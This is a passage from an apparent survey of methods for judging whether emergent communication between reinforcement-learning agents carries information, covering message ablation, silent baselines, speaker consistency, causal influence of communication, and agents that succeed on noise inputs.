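Here x comes from what the agent sees, and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the three places of the message, exactly one of which is 1 and the others 0. During training, the sum in brackets is always 1, so the last two terms cancel, the score is x, and the receiver does the same thing whichever message arrives. If we delete the message by setting all three places to 0, the score becomes x − 2, and the receiver stands still whenever x is between 0 and 2. The team's reward may fall sharply, although the messages never gave the receiver any information.

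In *Message-Dropout*, Kim, Cho and Sung (2019) trained teams of simulated pursuers to surround evaders on a grid, with each pursuer sending everything it saw to the others. After training, they cut all the links and replaced the messages with zeros. The pursuers then caught fewer evaders than agents that had trained without a channel. The drop in performance after the cut would therefore overstate the value of the messages, because the cut itself caused some of the damage.

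The same experiments show why the lack of a higher reward is weak evidence too. With eight pursuers and all links working, agents with an ordinary channel caught fewer evaders than silent ones. Kim and colleagues think that the longer input made learning harder. When they randomly dropped 20 to 30% of the messages during training, agents with a channel did better than silent ones. The information was useful, but the agents trained without dropped messages had not learned to use it.

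Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training each algorithm from scratch twice, with a channel and without one. The silent agents then learn under the conditions in which we test them, and can find conventions and side channels. Papers can mean different things by "no communication". In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), for example, agents in that condition cannot attend to each other when they choose actions, but the part of the system that learns still has access to all of them. The paper notes that this does not test training without communication.

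Another option is to fill the channel with random symbols throughout training, so that both teams have the same network and the same kind of input. Lowe and colleagues did this in games whose payoffs changed at random every round. With two actions per player, the average reward was 1.43 with real messages and 1.42 with random ones. With four actions it was 1.63 and 1.60, and with eight it was 1.12 and 1.13. These differences are all within the margin of error. A third approach is to remove messages and let the agents adapt. *MUTE* (2026) trains a team with a channel for 2 million steps, and later trains the agents for 1.5 million steps to do without redundant messages, aiming to keep the team's reward unchanged.

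If a team retrained without messages earns as much reward as a team that has them, this shows only that the task can be done without messages. The team with messages may still have relied on them. Research on which inputs a network relies on has a similar problem. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed deleting the inputs that seem most important and then retraining the network to see whether its accuracy falls. If several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) describes how the deleted inputs can look less important than they were because the retrained network learns from whatever remains.

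The silent team must also match the talking team in everything except the channel. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) taught agents to describe what they saw in a tiny human-made language, with words such as "North" for the position of prey, and to send each other these descriptions. These agents caught prey better than ordinary silent agents, but so did agents that learned the language and never sent a message. Learning to describe the scene had improved their networks, so part of the advantage would have remained without any messages.

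### Robots that can feel each other move

Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, measured how much a communication channel helps when the agents' bodies may already convey the information. They built three simulated arenas with two robots in each. One robot, the sender, sees which of four goals is the right one, and the other must act on this without seeing it. The sender can choose one of four symbols (2 bits) per decision.

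In the uncoupled arena, a drone sees the goal and a ground vehicle has to drive there, and the two never touch. In the partially coupled arena, two arms carry a bar held only by friction. In the rigidly coupled arena, two humanoids carry a box by fixed handles. An arm that can see the bar can follow wherever its partner steers the bar, without any message. To close this side channel, the researchers blanked out the partner's hand and the bar's position, tilt and movement in the second arm's observations.

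They compared a learned sender with an engineered one that encodes the goal as a symbol by a fixed rule, so only the receiver has to learn how to use the symbol. They also trained silent pairs. The table gives the average success rates over 25 training runs per condition, each with a different random seed.

| Arena | Engineered sender | Learned sender | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled (drone and vehicle) | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.000 |
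| Partially coupled (two arms) | 0.936 | 0.562 | 0.494 |
| Rigidly coupled (two humanoids) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

In the rigidly coupled arena, the humanoids do as well without messages as with any communication channel. Each can sense from its own joints where the other is pulling, so a message would give it no new information. A success rate of 1.000 with learned messages is therefore no evidence of communication there. Chauhan and Bera argue that the same problem affects most work on continuous robot control, because a popular benchmark divides the joints of a single robot body among several agents. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* reports its no-communication test on that benchmark.

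In the uncoupled arena, by contrast, the learned sender scored 0.983 and silence scored 0.000. The learned messages clearly work there, although receivers from other training runs could seldom use them. But the silent score is too low to be a fair baseline, because the silent vehicle had learned to stand still. Chauhan and Bera wrote a simple program that drives to one of the four sectors without any message, and it found the goal in 24.2% of games. They therefore put the learned sender's gain at 0.740 instead of 0.983.

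The same doubt applies to another result from Hill and colleagues. On a ten-by-ten grid where agents saw only nearby cells, pairs with a one-bit channel succeeded in 30.8% of games and silent pairs in 0.0%. The researchers concluded that the task requires communication. But the agents could see up to two cells away and had 200 steps, and searching the whole grid takes a few dozen. A competent silent pair would succeed at least some of the time, so a score of zero suggests that the silent agents failed to learn.

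In the partially coupled arena, pairs with a learned sender scored 0.562 and silent pairs scored 0.494, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.400). The learned sender's score is well above the 0.25 expected from blind guessing among four goals, but pairs could achieve most of it without communicating. The engineered sender did much better with the same four symbols, so the size of the channel can't explain the gap between the two senders. Hill and colleagues didn't control for channel size when they compared a learned protocol with an engineered one. Their learned message was a single bit, while their engineered message consisted of eight symbols with eight options each, or up to 24 bits.

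A different learning method, which treats each symbol as an action to be learned by trial and error, did better in this arena. It scored 0.691, which was 0.196 above silence but still 0.245 below the engineered sender. So learned messages can help with this task, and the result depends on the training method and the seeds. For both learned and silent pairs, many runs either nearly always succeeded or mostly failed, so a study with three or four runs per condition could easily have found a large gain or none.

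We should be more careful about claiming that physical coupling determines how useful a channel is, because the three arenas also differ in their robots and tasks. The setup with blanked-out observations could in principle isolate the effect of coupling, since the researchers could run the same arms with the side channel open, but they say they have not yet measured this.

### Starting with a receiver that already listens

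The engineered sender shows that two bits are enough for the two arms to succeed. Chauhan and Bera consider three reasons why learned senders fall short. The learned channel may be unable to express a good protocol, training may fail to find one, or training may find one and then lose it.

To tell these apart, they started new runs from the final networks of the engineered runs. In the engineered runs, the receiver had learned to act on the symbols, but a script had chosen them, so the sender's message network had learned nothing. The new runs therefore began with a receiver that already acted on the symbols and a sender that still had to learn what to send.

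The average success rate rose from 0.562 to 0.857. Of the 25 seeds, 16 improved, 7 stayed the same and 2 got worse. The engineered sender was still ahead by 0.079, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.090). These results show that the learned channel can express a good protocol and that the protocol survives further training. Chauhan and Bera conclude by elimination that the difficulty is discovering the protocol. Foerster and colleagues described the same obstacle in 2016, noting that useful sending and useful receiving have to arise together.

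The size of the improvement is less informative, as Chauhan and Bera say. Besides a receiver that listens, the new runs inherited both robots' motor skills and the network that estimates future reward. They also trained for 15 million steps on top of the 15 million in the engineered runs. Any of these could have helped.

The engineered pairs learned to carry the bar from scratch in 15 million steps, so lack of motor skill alone probably doesn't explain the poor results of ordinary runs. But learning to carry the bar and inventing a code at the same time may take longer, and the researchers did not test longer training. Another useful test would be to start runs from the finished networks of silent pairs, which have motor skills but have never listened to anything. If those runs improved as much as the runs with a ready-made listener, the listener would not be the reason for the improvement.

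### How much of a gain comes from what the message says

Even a gain over a well-trained silent team can have several sources. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) separates some of them in a system where one language model passes its internal activations to another instead of text. The models were not trained together for reward, so this is not emergent communication, but the problem of interpreting a gain is the same.

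They gave the receiving model one of four kinds of message while keeping its prompt, its weights and everything after the message the same:

- no message;
- the message that the sender produced for the question at hand;
- a message of similar length that the sender produced for another question in the same test;
- a message that the receiver produced for itself, with the same amount of computation.

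The message about another question lets us split the total effect of the channel exactly. If A is accuracy,

A(right question) − A(none) = [A(other question) − A(none)] + [A(right question) − A(other question)].

The first bracket is the effect that remains when the message is about the wrong question. The second is the additional effect of content specific to this question. The next table gives the results, in percentage points, for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

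| Test and model | Total effect | Effect of a message about another question | Added by question-specific content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4 billion | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8 billion | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, 4 billion | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8 billion | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

For the smaller model on GSM8K, receiving a message about another question lowers the score by 6.17 points, and replacing it with a message about the right question raises the score by 5.17. These effects nearly cancel, so the channel's total effect is small. For the larger model, both estimates have the opposite sign.

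The arithmetic would work with any message in the middle, so what the two parts mean depends on what that message does. A message about another question may mislead the receiver, and some of the 6.17 points may reflect harm from wrong content, which the right message never had. In that case, the 5.17 points partly measure harm avoided. A random or blank message would avoid this problem but bring back the unfamiliar input that makes cutting a channel unreliable. For this reason, Zhang and Emu use scrambled messages only as side checks. Their samples are also small. The MATH-500 results come from one run on 60 questions for the smaller model and 40 for the larger, and the 95% interval for the smaller model's 6.67 points runs from 0.42 to 12.50.

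Comparing the sender's message with one the receiver writes for itself tests whether a second agent is needed. On GSM8K, the smaller model did 2.00 points better with its own message than with the sender's, though the difference could be chance. The sender's message had useful content, but the receiver could have produced it alone. On MATH-500, the larger model did 10.00 points better with the sender's message than with its own. The same question arises for reward-trained agents that see the same scene, because an extra network's computation can raise the score without giving the receiver any information it couldn't have worked out itself.

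On MATH-500, 8.33 points of the 15-point gain remained when the message was about a different problem, so even a gain that large is hard to interpret as evidence that agents share useful information. A gain near zero is equally hard to interpret because, as the GSM8K result shows, a receiver can depend heavily on a message's content while the team's score hardly changes.

For agents trained together, we can make the same comparison by giving the receiver messages recorded in a different game. If the team still beats well-trained silent agents by the same margin, its advantage doesn't come from information the sender gives about the current game.

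## Can messages carry information that no one uses?

A sender's messages can predict what it will do next even if its partner ignores all of them. The earlier example of an agent that emits one symbol before turning left and another before turning right was imaginary, but Lowe and colleagues produced something close to it with trained networks. Their agents counted as communicating by the measures most researchers used at the time. On the main one, the agents scored about the same when the researchers replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent could read it.

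### Signalling without listening

Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, where an agent's behaviour changes with the messages it receives. An agent gains nothing by signalling to a partner that doesn't listen, so we might expect signalling only where there is listening. Most of the measures in use in 2019 tested only for signalling, so researchers who relied on them could not have noticed if this expectation was wrong.

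A receiver meets the formal definition of positive listening if it behaves at all differently after some message than when the message input is all zeros. The receiver in the earlier example would therefore count as listening, because it stands still when we delete its messages, even though it responds identically to all three real ones. A proper test has to compare real messages with each other, as the measure proposed by Lowe and colleagues does.

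The experiments used matrix games such as Battle of the Sexes, in which a table lists each player's payoff for every combination of actions. Agents that played the same table repeatedly settled into habits, so the researchers drew new payoffs every round from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. Each player had its own payoffs, so the players' interests agreed in some games and conflicted in others.

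At the start of a round, both agents see both players' payoffs. One agent sends a symbol, and the other reads it and sends a symbol back. Then both act at once. Each player had two, four or eight actions, with vocabularies of four, six and ten symbols respectively. The agents learned with REINFORCE, and each had a single network whose last hidden layer fed separate outputs for the action and the message.

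Since both agents see all the payoffs, neither has private information about the state of the world. The only useful thing a message can convey is what its sender is about to do.

### Speaker consistency

Speaker consistency measures how well messages convey this. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a version scaled to run from 0 to 1. Lowe and colleagues use the unscaled form,

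SC = Σ p(a, m) · ln [ p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of an action and a message, p(a, m) is the share of games in which the sender emits m and then does a, and p(a) and p(m) are the shares of games with that action and with that message. This is the mutual information between an agent's messages and its own next action. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

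Suppose a sender has two actions and two messages, and we observe these shares:

| | Then does a0 | Then does a1 |
|---|---|---|
| Emits m0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Emits m1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each action and each message occurs half the time, so if they were unrelated, every cell would be 0.25. The sum is 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.25), or about 0.19 nats. The maximum for two equally likely actions is ln 2, about 0.69. Anyone who knows this sender's habits can predict its action 80% of the time from its message, compared with 50% without the message.

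With two actions, the trained agents scored 0.20, almost the same as this sender. The table shows their score and the scores for several control conditions.

| Condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random symbol replaces every message before delivery | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output keeps its random starting weights | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
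| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Agents emit random symbols | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In the second condition, the scores compare each agent's action with the message it tried to send, which nobody received. Speaker consistency was still as high as in ordinary training, within the margin of error. Since no message could influence anyone, higher reward from signalling can't explain this consistency. The same pattern appeared when the agents played repeatedly, remembered the last five rounds and used a different learning algorithm.

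### Why the messages matched the actions

Messages can follow the intended action because the action and message outputs share a hidden layer. The action output is linear, so it can only compare weighted sums of the hidden units. To choose well, the network has to map games that call for different actions to different regions of hidden activity. The message output also computes weighted sums of these units, so even with random weights it will usually favour different symbols in different regions.

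A toy network makes this concrete. Suppose the two hidden units have activity (2, 0) whenever the agent is going to do a0, and (0, 2) whenever it is going to do a1. The message output has never had any training, and its random weights are these:

- score for m0: 0.3 × (first unit) − 0.5 × (second unit)
- score for m1: −0.2 × (first unit) + 0.4 × (second unit)

Before action a0, the scores are 0.6 and −0.4, so the agent emits m0 with probability 0.73. Before a1, the scores are −1.0 and 0.8, so it emits m1 with probability 0.86. If the two actions are equally common, speaker consistency is again about 0.19 nats, although this agent has not learned to signal.

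Lowe and colleagues have three kinds of evidence for this account. First, leaving the message output untrained barely lowered speaker consistency, and raised it in the largest games. Second, a plot of the last hidden layer's activity showed the games grouped by action when actions and messages shared the layer, but not when messages had a separate network. Third, using separate networks removed most of the effect, though with four actions about a quarter of it remained, well above the level of random symbols. The researchers' statement that it disappeared completely is therefore slightly too strong.

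### What the messages did to the other agent

Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication as a measure of listening. In one game, they hold everything but the message fixed, feed the receiver each possible message, and record how likely it is to choose each action. They weight each message by the probability that the sender would send it in that game, compute the mutual information between message and action, and average the result over many games.

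Suppose the sender is equally likely to emit m0 or m1. After m0 the receiver does a0 with probability 0.9, and after m1 with probability 0.5, so its average is 0.7. The score for this game is

½ · [0.9 · ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.3)] + ½ · [0.5 · ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.3)] ≈ 0.10 nats.

A receiver that does the same thing whichever message arrives should score 0. In the reported results, however, the lowest possible score is the natural logarithm of the number of symbols, such as ln 4 ≈ 1.386 for a vocabulary of four. Averaging p(a, m) over the messages, instead of summing it as the formula requires, would produce exactly this offset. Whatever its cause, we have to subtract the offset before interpreting the scores.

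| | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible score | 1.386 | 1.792 | 2.303 |
| Average score | 1.408 | 1.797 | 2.303 |
| Difference | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Games within 2% of the lowest score | 89.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

In the games with four and eight actions, the messages had practically no effect on the receiver. With two actions, they affected the receiver in about one game in ten. If all the influence was in those games, it averaged about 0.2 nats there, more than in the worked example. Saying that receivers ignored the messages is therefore fair for the larger games but a slight exaggeration for the smallest.

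The measure also fails to detect listening when the sender is fully predictable. In Protocol A of Lewis's game, the sender always emits m0 in state s0. In a game with that state, m0 has probability 1, so the receiver's average behaviour is the same as its behaviour after m0, and the score is 0. The same happens in s1. A perfect protocol can therefore score 0, although Lowe and colleagues list a positive score as necessary for listening. Weighting all messages equally would fix this and give Protocol A a score of ln 2, but it would also count reactions to symbols that the sender never emits. The problem doesn't undermine the experiment itself, because the senders there were far from predictable. The average entropy of their message choice, which is 0 for a sender that always emits the same symbol, was between 0.86 and 1.12 nats.

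Although the messages were informative, the agents had little reason to use them, because they repeated what the payoffs already showed. The researchers trained small extra networks to predict an agent's action from what its partner could see, and the predictions were about as accurate without the message as with it. This fits the way the agents work. An agent draws its message from one output and its action from the other, and if it ignores messages when it acts, only the payoffs connect the two. Its partner sees those payoffs too, so a partner that had worked out the agent's rule would learn nothing more from the message.

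Signals can also vanish when they are redundant. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), simulated evolution shaped the controllers of small wheeled robots that searched for food. When the robots had a compass pointing to the food, their signal disappeared. Without the compass, a signal that other robots used appeared in two runs out of three. In the matrix games, the redundant signal persisted, probably because it carried no penalty and the shared layer produced it automatically.

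### What the other measures miss

Some other measures would have given the same false impression. One is context independence, which measures how closely each concept, such as "red", is matched to its own symbol. For each concept, we find the symbol that most strongly indicates it, multiply the probability of the symbol given the concept by the probability of the concept given the symbol, and average the products over concepts. A perfect one-to-one vocabulary scores 1. If a sender uses two synonyms for each concept equally often, the score drops to 0.5, although a receiver could still understand every message. Researchers have to supply the list of concepts, and the calculation leaves out the receiver. In the matrix games, the score was 0.41 for trained agents with two actions and 0.14 for agents emitting random symbols.

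Some papers report the entropy of the messages. Low entropy for a given input means the sender consistently uses the same message for it, and in the matrix games trained agents had lower entropy than random ones. But an agent that sends symbol 7 in every situation also has an entropy of 0, and its messages give its partner no information.

Instantaneous coordination, also from Jaques and colleagues, is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's next action, calculated over all games together. Lowe and colleagues show how it can fail to detect that a receiver is responding to messages. Suppose the sender always truthfully announces its action, and the receiver chooses the best reply. In half the games, the payoffs make a0 the best reply to m0 and a1 the best reply to m1. In the other half, the best replies are swapped. Over all games, each combination of message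 and reply occurs a quarter of the time, so the measure is 0. But within every game, changing the message changes the reply, and calculating the influence game by game, with the two messages equally likely, gives 0.69 nats.

If all the receiver's weights on the message input are zero, it can't be listening, and this is the most conclusive negative test available. Non-zero weights don't show that it is listening, since the earlier receiver has a weight of 2 on each of the three messages and responds identically to all of them. In the matrix games, the weights on the messages were about as large as those on the payoffs, but this doesn't show that the receivers used the messages.

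Lowe and colleagues conjecture that the failure they describe can happen whenever an agent's messages and actions share layers, as they do in many designs, and they expect it to turn up occasionally. It can't arise in this form in a standard referential game, because the sender only sends messages. Shared layers don't guarantee unused messages, since a receiver that needs the information may still learn to use a signal that appeared by accident. Lowe and colleagues warn more generally that a correlation between messages and something else can't establish that an agent is listening, and they recommend changing the messages and observing what happens.

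### Paying agents to influence each other

If agents ignore messages because nothing gets the exchange started, one remedy is to reward influence directly. Jaques and colleagues gave senders a second reward for each message,

c = Σ D_KL[ p(a | m, s) ‖ p(a | s) ],

where the sum runs over the other agents. Here p(a | m, s) is the probability that another agent chooses action a after the message in its situation s, p(a | s) is that probability averaged over the messages the sender might have sent, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of their ratio. In the worked example above, m0 would earn 0.12 and m1 would earn 0.09, and their average is the causal influence of 0.10. The measure and this reward are therefore nearly the same quantity, which the two groups developed at about the same time.

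The agents played two games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent cleans a river, which earns no reward. In Harvest, the agents share a limited supply of apples. Each agent receives its own reward, and selfish play earns more in the short run. The influence reward trained only the message output, while the action output learned only from the reward for apples. In both games, agents with the influence reward learned faster and earned more in total for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the message output no reward for apples.

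Jaques and colleagues argue that messages can influence a receiver only if they are useful to it, because the receiver can ignore them and learns only from its own reward. This is a good argument that the sender isn't manipulating the receiver, but it doesn't show that the messages convey what the sender knows. A receiver can also earn more reward by following a random message that helps the two agents coordinate.

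Jaques and colleagues' evidence that the receivers listened is mixed. Agents with the influence reward had higher speaker consistency than agents with the same network and no such reward, so shared layers can't explain the difference, but speaker consistency doesn't measure how receivers respond. Instantaneous coordination was high only when the researchers counted only moments when influence was at or above its average. An agent's influence exceeded its average less than 10% of the time, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to receivers listening only when it helps them. But selecting moments when the receiver reacted strongly to a message will tend to raise any measure of how closely its reactions follow messages. They also found that agents influenced more often got more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest over 100 combinations of settings and random seeds.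 The messages may have helped, but it is also possible that settings which made agents learn well in general both increased their reward and made them more responsive.

The influence reward also produced communication without a message channel. In a version where agents could influence each other only through their actions, one agent in Cleanup learned to move only when going after an apple. Its movements showed the others whether there were apples they couldn't see.

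### Helping each side to start

In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) turned Lowe and colleagues' two halves of communication, positive signalling and positive listening, into training objectives. They wanted to overcome the obstacle Foerster and colleagues had described, that useful sending and useful receiving have to arise together. Researchers often add a bonus for random behaviour to encourage exploration, which makes this harder because it pushes the sender back towards random messages.

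Their signalling objective rewards a sender for using all its symbols about equally often overall while being fairly predictable in any given situation. The listening objective rewards a receiver for behaving differently from how it would behave without messages. To estimate how it would behave without them, the researchers set the receiver's messages to zero and trained it to predict its own ordinary choices. Because of this training, blank messages are not an unfamiliar input. The method also detects listening that causal influence misses. In Lewis's game under Protocol A, the receiver would predict each act with probability 0.5 without messages but is certain with one, so it counts as listening.

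Eccles and colleagues warn that most behaviour that satisfies these objectives is useless for the task. The objectives only have to get the agents to use the channel, after which ordinary reward can shape the protocol.

In the first test, the sender and the receiver each saw a different handwritten digit, and the receiver had to name the sum. Without communication, the best possible success rate is 10%. The researchers trained 50 pairs in each condition and counted a run as good if its final success rate was above 20%.

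| Extra objective | Good runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Influence reward for the sender | 0% |
| Listening | 88% |
| Signalling | 98% |
| Both | 100% |

The influence reward fails here because it gives the sender no reason to send different symbols for different digits. Eccles and colleagues point out that, for a given receiver, the sender has the most influence when it sends whichever symbol affects that receiver most, regardless of which digit the sender sees.

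Their second test, Treasure Hunt, was closer to the situated games in which communication is hard to detect. One agent could see which of four tunnels held treasure but couldn't reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search. A run counted as good if its final reward exceeded 13, the highest that any of 50 pairs without a channel achieved, which is an appropriate and demanding baseline. With a channel, 28% of ordinary pairs exceeded it, compared with 84% of pairs trained with the signalling objective, 64% with the listening objective and 94% with both. The influence reward again gave no significant improvement.

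The researchers also checked that the receivers were acting on the messages. In a typical successful pair, one symbol meant that the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75% of the time. When the researchers replaced the messages with that symbol, the collecting agent reached the tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when they left the messages alone. Most pairs found only partial solutions, though, such as reporting on one tunnel and leaving the other agent to search the rest.

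### How the remedies have fared

Other groups have found the biases helpful but unreliable. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021) compared them with training each agent to compress what it sees into a message from which it could reconstruct the scene. The comparison used three tasks. In the first, two agents had to tell each other what kind of thing was in a photograph. In the second, two agents had to open a red door before a blue one. In the third, three agents had to find a goal quickly.

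| Method | Photographs (reward) | Doors (reward) | Goal (steps, fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Channel, trained by reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Channel, reward and both biases | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Channel, compressed observations | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

The biases made a large difference with the doors but little with the photographs, where Lin and colleagues describe the result as close to guessing. They complain that the biases need tuning for each task, and that the influence reward requires agents either to have access to each other's policies or to stay close together. However, the silent agents scored only 0.123 on the doors, even though a single agent can open both in the right order without any messages. This low score shows that the silent agents failed to learn, so the gain from communication is smaller than it looks.

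Compression guarantees positive signalling, because a message has to describe the scene. But the sender no longer learns from reward what to say, so the method does not answer the original question of whether reward alone can produce communication. When Lin and colleagues trained the messages on reward as well, performance fell in two of the three tasks and stayed about the same in the third.

In *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023), Lo, Foerster and colleagues trained agents to send similar messages at nearby points in the same game and different messages in different games. This method outperformed both compression and the listening bias. Agents trained this way also described the same scene more alike, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.98, compared with 0.49 to 0.66 for agents with the listening bias.

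One of their tests shows that agents can perform differently even when their messages carry similar amounts of information. They trained a separate network to work out from the messages which of five regions contained the goal, with a chance level of 20%. It was right 78% of the time for agents with the listening bias and 76% for agents with compressed messages, a difference within the margin of error. But agents with compressed messages did better in the task, so the two groups were not equally good at using the information.

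Later work that isn't about messages also rewards influence. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rewards an agent when its actions affect what happens to another agent next.

Some recent experiments with language models test listening separately. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play matrix games after exchanging sequences of ten numbers with no assigned meaning. The numbers were less random than a computer's pseudorandom ones, but this shows structure only on the sender's side, so the researchers also tested whether the models' actions depended on the numbers they received. The actions did depend on the numbers when another model had written them. When a random generator supplied them, the researchers found no dependence in single games and only chance-level dependence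 in repeated ones. The models received no reward for agreeing on a code, and the effect of the messages on cooperation differed from model to model.

No measure of listening is generally accepted yet. Peters (2025), in *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems*, objects that the causal influence of communication mostly measures obedience and overlooks agents that assess a message and reject it. The problem appears in the earlier game in which s0 is very common and the sender is right only three times in four. A receiver that always obeys scores 0.56 nats on causal influence. A receiver that accounts for the sender's unreliability always does a0, so it scores 0, although it earns more reward.

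A score of 0 can therefore come from a receiver that has good reason to reject the messages or from one that can't read them. Because the measure gives a score for each game, we could try to tell these apart by using a sender reliable enough to be worth following and letting the receiver see the state in only some games. A receiver that weighs messages against what it sees should follow them mainly when it can't see the state, whereas one that can't read them would score 0 in both kinds of game.

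## What are the messages about?

In a standard referential game, the message is the receiver's only information about the target, so a high score shows that the agents communicate successfully, but not what their messages refer to. Lazaridou and colleagues believed that the symbols in their game captured general properties of objects. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated the experiment, which Baroni had helped design, and examined how the agents represented the photographs. They concluded that the agents had agreed on a code that had little to do with the objects pictured.

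### Two games with the same photographs

Bouchacourt and Baroni rebuilt both versions of the game with the same 463 concepts. In the same-image game, the sender and the receiver see the same two photographs. In the different-image game, they see different photographs of the same two concepts, so a sender that sees one beaver must direct the receiver to a different one. Lazaridou and colleagues had added the different-image game to push agents towards concepts, since details of one photograph are useless to a receiver looking at another.

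The researchers trained 100 pairs of agents on each game, starting each pair from different random weights. They counted a pair as successful if it won at least 80% of its validation games. Ninety-six pairs succeeded in the same-image game, but only 19 did in the different-image game.

The agents in these games receive each photograph only as a list of 4,096 numbers from one of the top layers of VGG, a network that other researchers had trained to sort photographs into categories. Photographs of the same kind of object usually have similar lists. Each agent converts the list it receives into a shorter one of its own, which it uses to choose symbols or pictures. Bouchacourt and Baroni expected the agents to preserve the similarities between the original lists, because these would have been enough to win.

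### Comparing how two networks see

We can't compare the sender's list with the receiver's entry by entry, because the fifth number in one doesn't correspond to the fifth number in the other. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, instead compares which pictures have similar lists in each network. For each network, we calculate how similar the lists are for every pair of pictures and rank the pairs by similarity. We then correlate the two rankings. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

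Suppose we have photographs of two dogs and a car, and find these similarities:

| Pair | Input from VGG | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dog and second dog | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second dog and car | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| First dog and car | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

The sender and the receiver rank the pairs in the same order, so their score with each other is 1. Both treat the second dog as more like the car than like the other dog, so each scores only 0.5 with the input.

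The trained agents showed the same pattern over thousands of photographs they had not seen in training.

| Game | Pairs of agents | Sender with receiver | Sender with input | Receiver with input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same images, successful | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same images, failed | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different images, successful | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different images, failed | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

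In the same-image game, the successful agents agreed almost perfectly with each other but only weakly with the input, while the few that failed stayed closer to the input. This suggests that agents have to drift from the input to communicate. The different-image game supports this less, because its failed pairs drifted at least as far as the successful ones.

Bouchacourt and Baroni found that photographs of the same concept became less alike inside the agents, relative to an average pair. In the input, two such photographs were 1.94 standard deviations more alike than an average pair, but in the senders from the same-image game they were only 0.57 more alike. Two avocados went from a similarity of 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. A harmless explanation for the drift would predict the opposite. An agent that never has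 to tell one dog from another could lose the ability to do so, much as people hear slightly different sounds as the same vowel, and photographs of the same concept would then become more alike.

The different-image game did better on this measure. The similarity between photographs of the same concept still fell, but only to 1.07, and the similarity between photographs of the same broad class, such as mammals or furniture, rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.75. These agents may have learned something about kinds of objects.

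Representational similarity analysis examines what happens inside the agents before they choose a symbol. According to the survey *Emergent Language* (2024), this method doesn't apply directly to the messages. To find out what the symbols track, researchers also have to look at how the agents use them.

### Success on pure noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni therefore gave the trained agents pairs of random vectors instead of photographs. The next table shows how often the best pair of agents from each game won. Guessing wins 50% of the time.

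| Training game | Same images | Different images | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different images | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents almost always identified the right vector even when the vectors were noise, which contains no objects and which they had never seen in training. A simple rule could produce this result. Suppose the agents look at just one of the 4,096 numbers in each vector. The sender emits m0 if the target has the higher value and m1 if it has the lower one, and the receiver picks accordingly. If a beaver has the value 0.7 and a bayonet 0.4, the message for the beaver is m0. If the next game pairs the same beaver with a truck at 0.9, the message for the beaver is m1. Neither symbol means "beaver", but the rule works whenever the two values differ, so it also works on noise, where two random numbers almost never tie.

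Another test supports this interpretation. The researchers drew 1,000 noise pairs and showed each pair to the sender twice, marking a different vector as the target each time. The sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. They concluded that the agents compare the two inputs on "inscrutable low-level relational properties" instead of naming them. The agents had no access to pixels, so "low-level" must mean patterns in VGG's vectors that don't correspond to objects.

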